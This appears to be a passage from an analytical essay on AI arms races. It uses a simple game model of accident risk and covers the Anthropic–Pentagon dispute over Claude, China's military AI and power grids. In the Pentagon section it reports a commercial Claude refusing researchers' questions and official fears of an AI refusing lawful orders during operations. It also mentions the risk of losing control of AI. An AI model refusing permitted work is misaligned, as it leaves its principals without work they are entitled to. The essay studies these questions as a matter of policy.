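Rivals may also disagree about how dangerous an AI is. Suppose the true accident probability in the original game is 2%, so every country should wait, but each of five countries has a 20% chance of underestimating it so badly that it deploys. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem *the unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper. When anyone can act alone, the most optimistic judgement decides what happens, even if all five countries are careful and honest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

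*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In the game, leaders can accept a risk that high without misjudging *p*. If they value the advantage at 100 instead of 10, their threshold rises from 1% to 10%. Anyone who argues that a rival's progress justifies more risk therefore has to explain how bad falling behind would be compared with an accident.

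Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, examined these accidents in *Technology Roulette* (2018). He accepted that the United States has strong reasons to want better weapons than its enemies, but argued that superiority is not the same as security. New technologies are complex and interact in ways their designers cannot foresee, so armed forces should expect accidents and sabotage. Threatening retaliation can discourage attacks, but it cannot prevent mistakes.

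Danzig added that military inventions spread, so an American advance may soon reach countries with less money for safety and less interest in it. Their accidents could harm Americans too. In the game, a country that teaches its rival to build an AI raises its expected losses even if its own AI never fails. Danzig also doubted that keeping people involved in decisions would protect much, because they would depend on information from machines.

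Danzig recommended that even enemy countries plan for accidents together. This can be in a country's own interest. At *p* = 0.5%, the country's expected loss from accidents with a rival's AI is 5, so giving the rival a safeguard that halves its failures would reduce that loss by 2.5. In the 1960s, American officials deliberately let the Soviet Union learn about the electronic locks they used to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such help works best with a rival that has already deployed, since a safeguard could also lead a rival that was holding back to deploy.

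### What would an unreliable weapon gain?

The case for speed assumes that deploying an AI brings an advantage. An unreliable one may not. Suppose an AI gains its owner 10 when it works, which is 60% of the time, but fails in the other 40% and gives the enemy the same advantage. The average gain is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

The highest acceptable accident probability then falls from 1% to 0.2%. Something like this happened to the Patriot missile system in 2003, when restrictions imposed after its mistaken shots effectively removed it from the war. Reliability matters less for cheap weapons used in large numbers. An army with 1,000 drones that miss half the time may still beat an army with none, as long as the misses don't hit anyone else.

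Countries can also adopt AI without letting it make critical decisions. The Decoder reports that a Navy AI program cut one submarine-planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. If officers then spent 20 hours checking the plan, they would still save 87% of the time. If AI that only advises brings 9 of the 10 units of advantage, letting it act alone adds one unit, which justifies an extra accident probability of only 0.1%. Letting AI act alone is worth much more against a missile that arrives in 30 seconds, so the argument for speed is strongest for systems such as Phalanx.

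One weakness of restraint is that a country may not know whether its rival is also holding back. Suppose both countries agree to wait, and each will deploy AI permanently if it catches the other cheating. At *p* = 0.5%, a country that cheats gains 5 in the first year, but both countries then lose 10 in every later year. If the chance that the rivalry continues for another year is always *q*, each country's expected total later loss is 10*q*/(1 − *q*). Cheating therefore leaves a country worse off if *q* is above one-third.

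This works only if cheating is visible, because a country that was never caught would gain 5 every year. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether its software waits for a person's approval before it fires. Agreements are therefore more promising for things outsiders can observe, such as where countries place autonomous weapons or how close drones may come to another country's ships. Such agreements would still leave many of the most dangerous software decisions unchecked.

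### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The question of who may hold back also arises inside the United States. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the ban.

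In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Hegseth's January strategy then extended that condition to all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that existing laws were not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The company said that giving up limits it considered essential would contradict its founding purpose.

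The Pentagon mainly objected that a supplier should not control lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that the military could call the company to ask for an exception. He also feared that the company might disable or change the model during a war. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. In February 2026, a Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. On that account, the dispute was more about who could rule out such weapons than about whether to build them now.

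Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argues that commanders face uncertainty if a supplier of essential AI keeps control over its lawful uses. A commander who relied on Claude for missile defence would need to know beforehand what it would refuse to do.

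On 27 February, after Anthropic refused a final demand, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. In early March, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both decisions and has won one case and lost the other.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the first designation was illegal, because the law required a risk of sabotage by an adversary. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and she permanently blocked the designation. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

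On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found that this law doesn't require malicious intent. The majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. It relied partly on an incident at another agency, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude had refused researchers' questions. Anthropic later fixed the problem. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

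On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

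The second designation remains in force for now. The Pentagon has cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its other contractors must remove Claude from their Pentagon work if a contracting officer orders it in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

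Neither court decided whether an autonomous weapon run by Claude would be safe. But the government's case makes it harder to dismiss the risk of imperfect alignment. An AI that refuses a lawful order in battle fails to do what its commander wants, and so does one that attacks the wrong target. The Pentagon considered the first risk serious enough to ban a supplier. Removing the contractual limits on Claude wouldn't make it more predictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the judges who later sided with the Pentagon worried during the appeal hearing that the model was "still unpredictable".

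The dispute also shows how little one company's restraint may achieve. Soon after the break with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has similar red lines but relies on contract terms and technical safeguards to maintain them. A government that wants fewer restrictions needs only one capable supplier to accept its terms, so the most permissive supplier has the same kind of influence as the most optimistic country.

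### China's approach

American officials usually have China in mind when they describe a race. According to The Decoder, researchers at Georgetown University analysed thousands of public procurement requests from the Chinese armed forces and found that China was testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, tracking ships and finding targets on land, at sea and in space. The requests are good evidence that China is adopting military AI widely, but weaker evidence that it will let AI attack without approval, because a system that finds a target may leave the decision to attack to an officer.

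In public, China puts more emphasis on restraint than Hegseth does. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, it proposed banning "unacceptable" ones, which it defined very narrowly. To qualify, a weapon had to be lethal, work without any human control, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately and teach itself behaviour beyond what people expected. An army could build a highly autonomous weapon with an off switch and still comply.

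Chinese specialists also have doubts about the technology. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews dozens of Chinese-language articles in which defence experts describe problems with data, testing and the trustworthiness of AI. American experts have much the same worries. China's leaders may also be cautious because they want firm political control over the armed forces, which a weapon that makes its own decisions could weaken. But officers who distrust their subordinates might prefer to rely on a machine.

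China and the United States therefore seem to differ less in their purchases than in their public statements. Each can cite the other's purchases as a reason to hurry, and neither can check how much its rival's AI decides on its own. Their shared statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons suggests that both governments consider some accidents too severe to risk for an advantage. In the game, *c* is so large for these accidents that even a small *p* is above the threshold.

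### Rivalry between power companies

The argument applies much less to power grids. If a neighbouring grid adopts AI and cuts its costs by 10%, its customers pay less, but nobody else loses power. The neighbour may even sell some of its cheaper electricity to grids without AI. Most of the benefit does not come at a rival's expense, so *a* in the game is small. A company that waits loses the savings it could have made, but the earlier break-even rule already includes them.

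A grid operator that delays using AI could lose some factories and data centres to grids with cheaper power, but losing even several large customers is much less serious than losing a war. For most businesses, the price difference would matter little. If electricity makes up 3% of a factory's costs, a 10% lower price reduces its total costs by only 0.3%. The effect would be larger for an aluminium smelter or a data centre, whose owners may choose a location mainly for its electricity.

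Electricity markets have some of the same rivalry as militaries. Power plant owners compete to sell electricity, and one with a faster AI may take profits from slower competitors without improving the grid. Each company could then feel pressure to give its software more freedom. A regulator can stop this by setting the same limits for everyone, inspecting the software and fining companies that break the rules, but rival countries have no such authority above them.

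The shared danger applies to power grids better than the rivalry does. Suppose an AI saves one grid $1 billion a year but adds a 0.8% yearly chance of a blackout that would cost that grid $100 billion. The expected loss is $800 million a year, which is less than the saving. If the blackout would also spread and do $50 billion of damage to neighbouring grids, the total expected loss rises to $1.2 billion a year, which is more than the saving. The neighbours should therefore have a say in the decision, even if they never buy the AI themselves.

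Attackers' use of AI gives a power company a better reason to adopt it quickly, but mainly for detecting intrusions and disconnecting the affected computers. The company can automate those tasks within strict limits and still have its operators balance electricity supply and demand.
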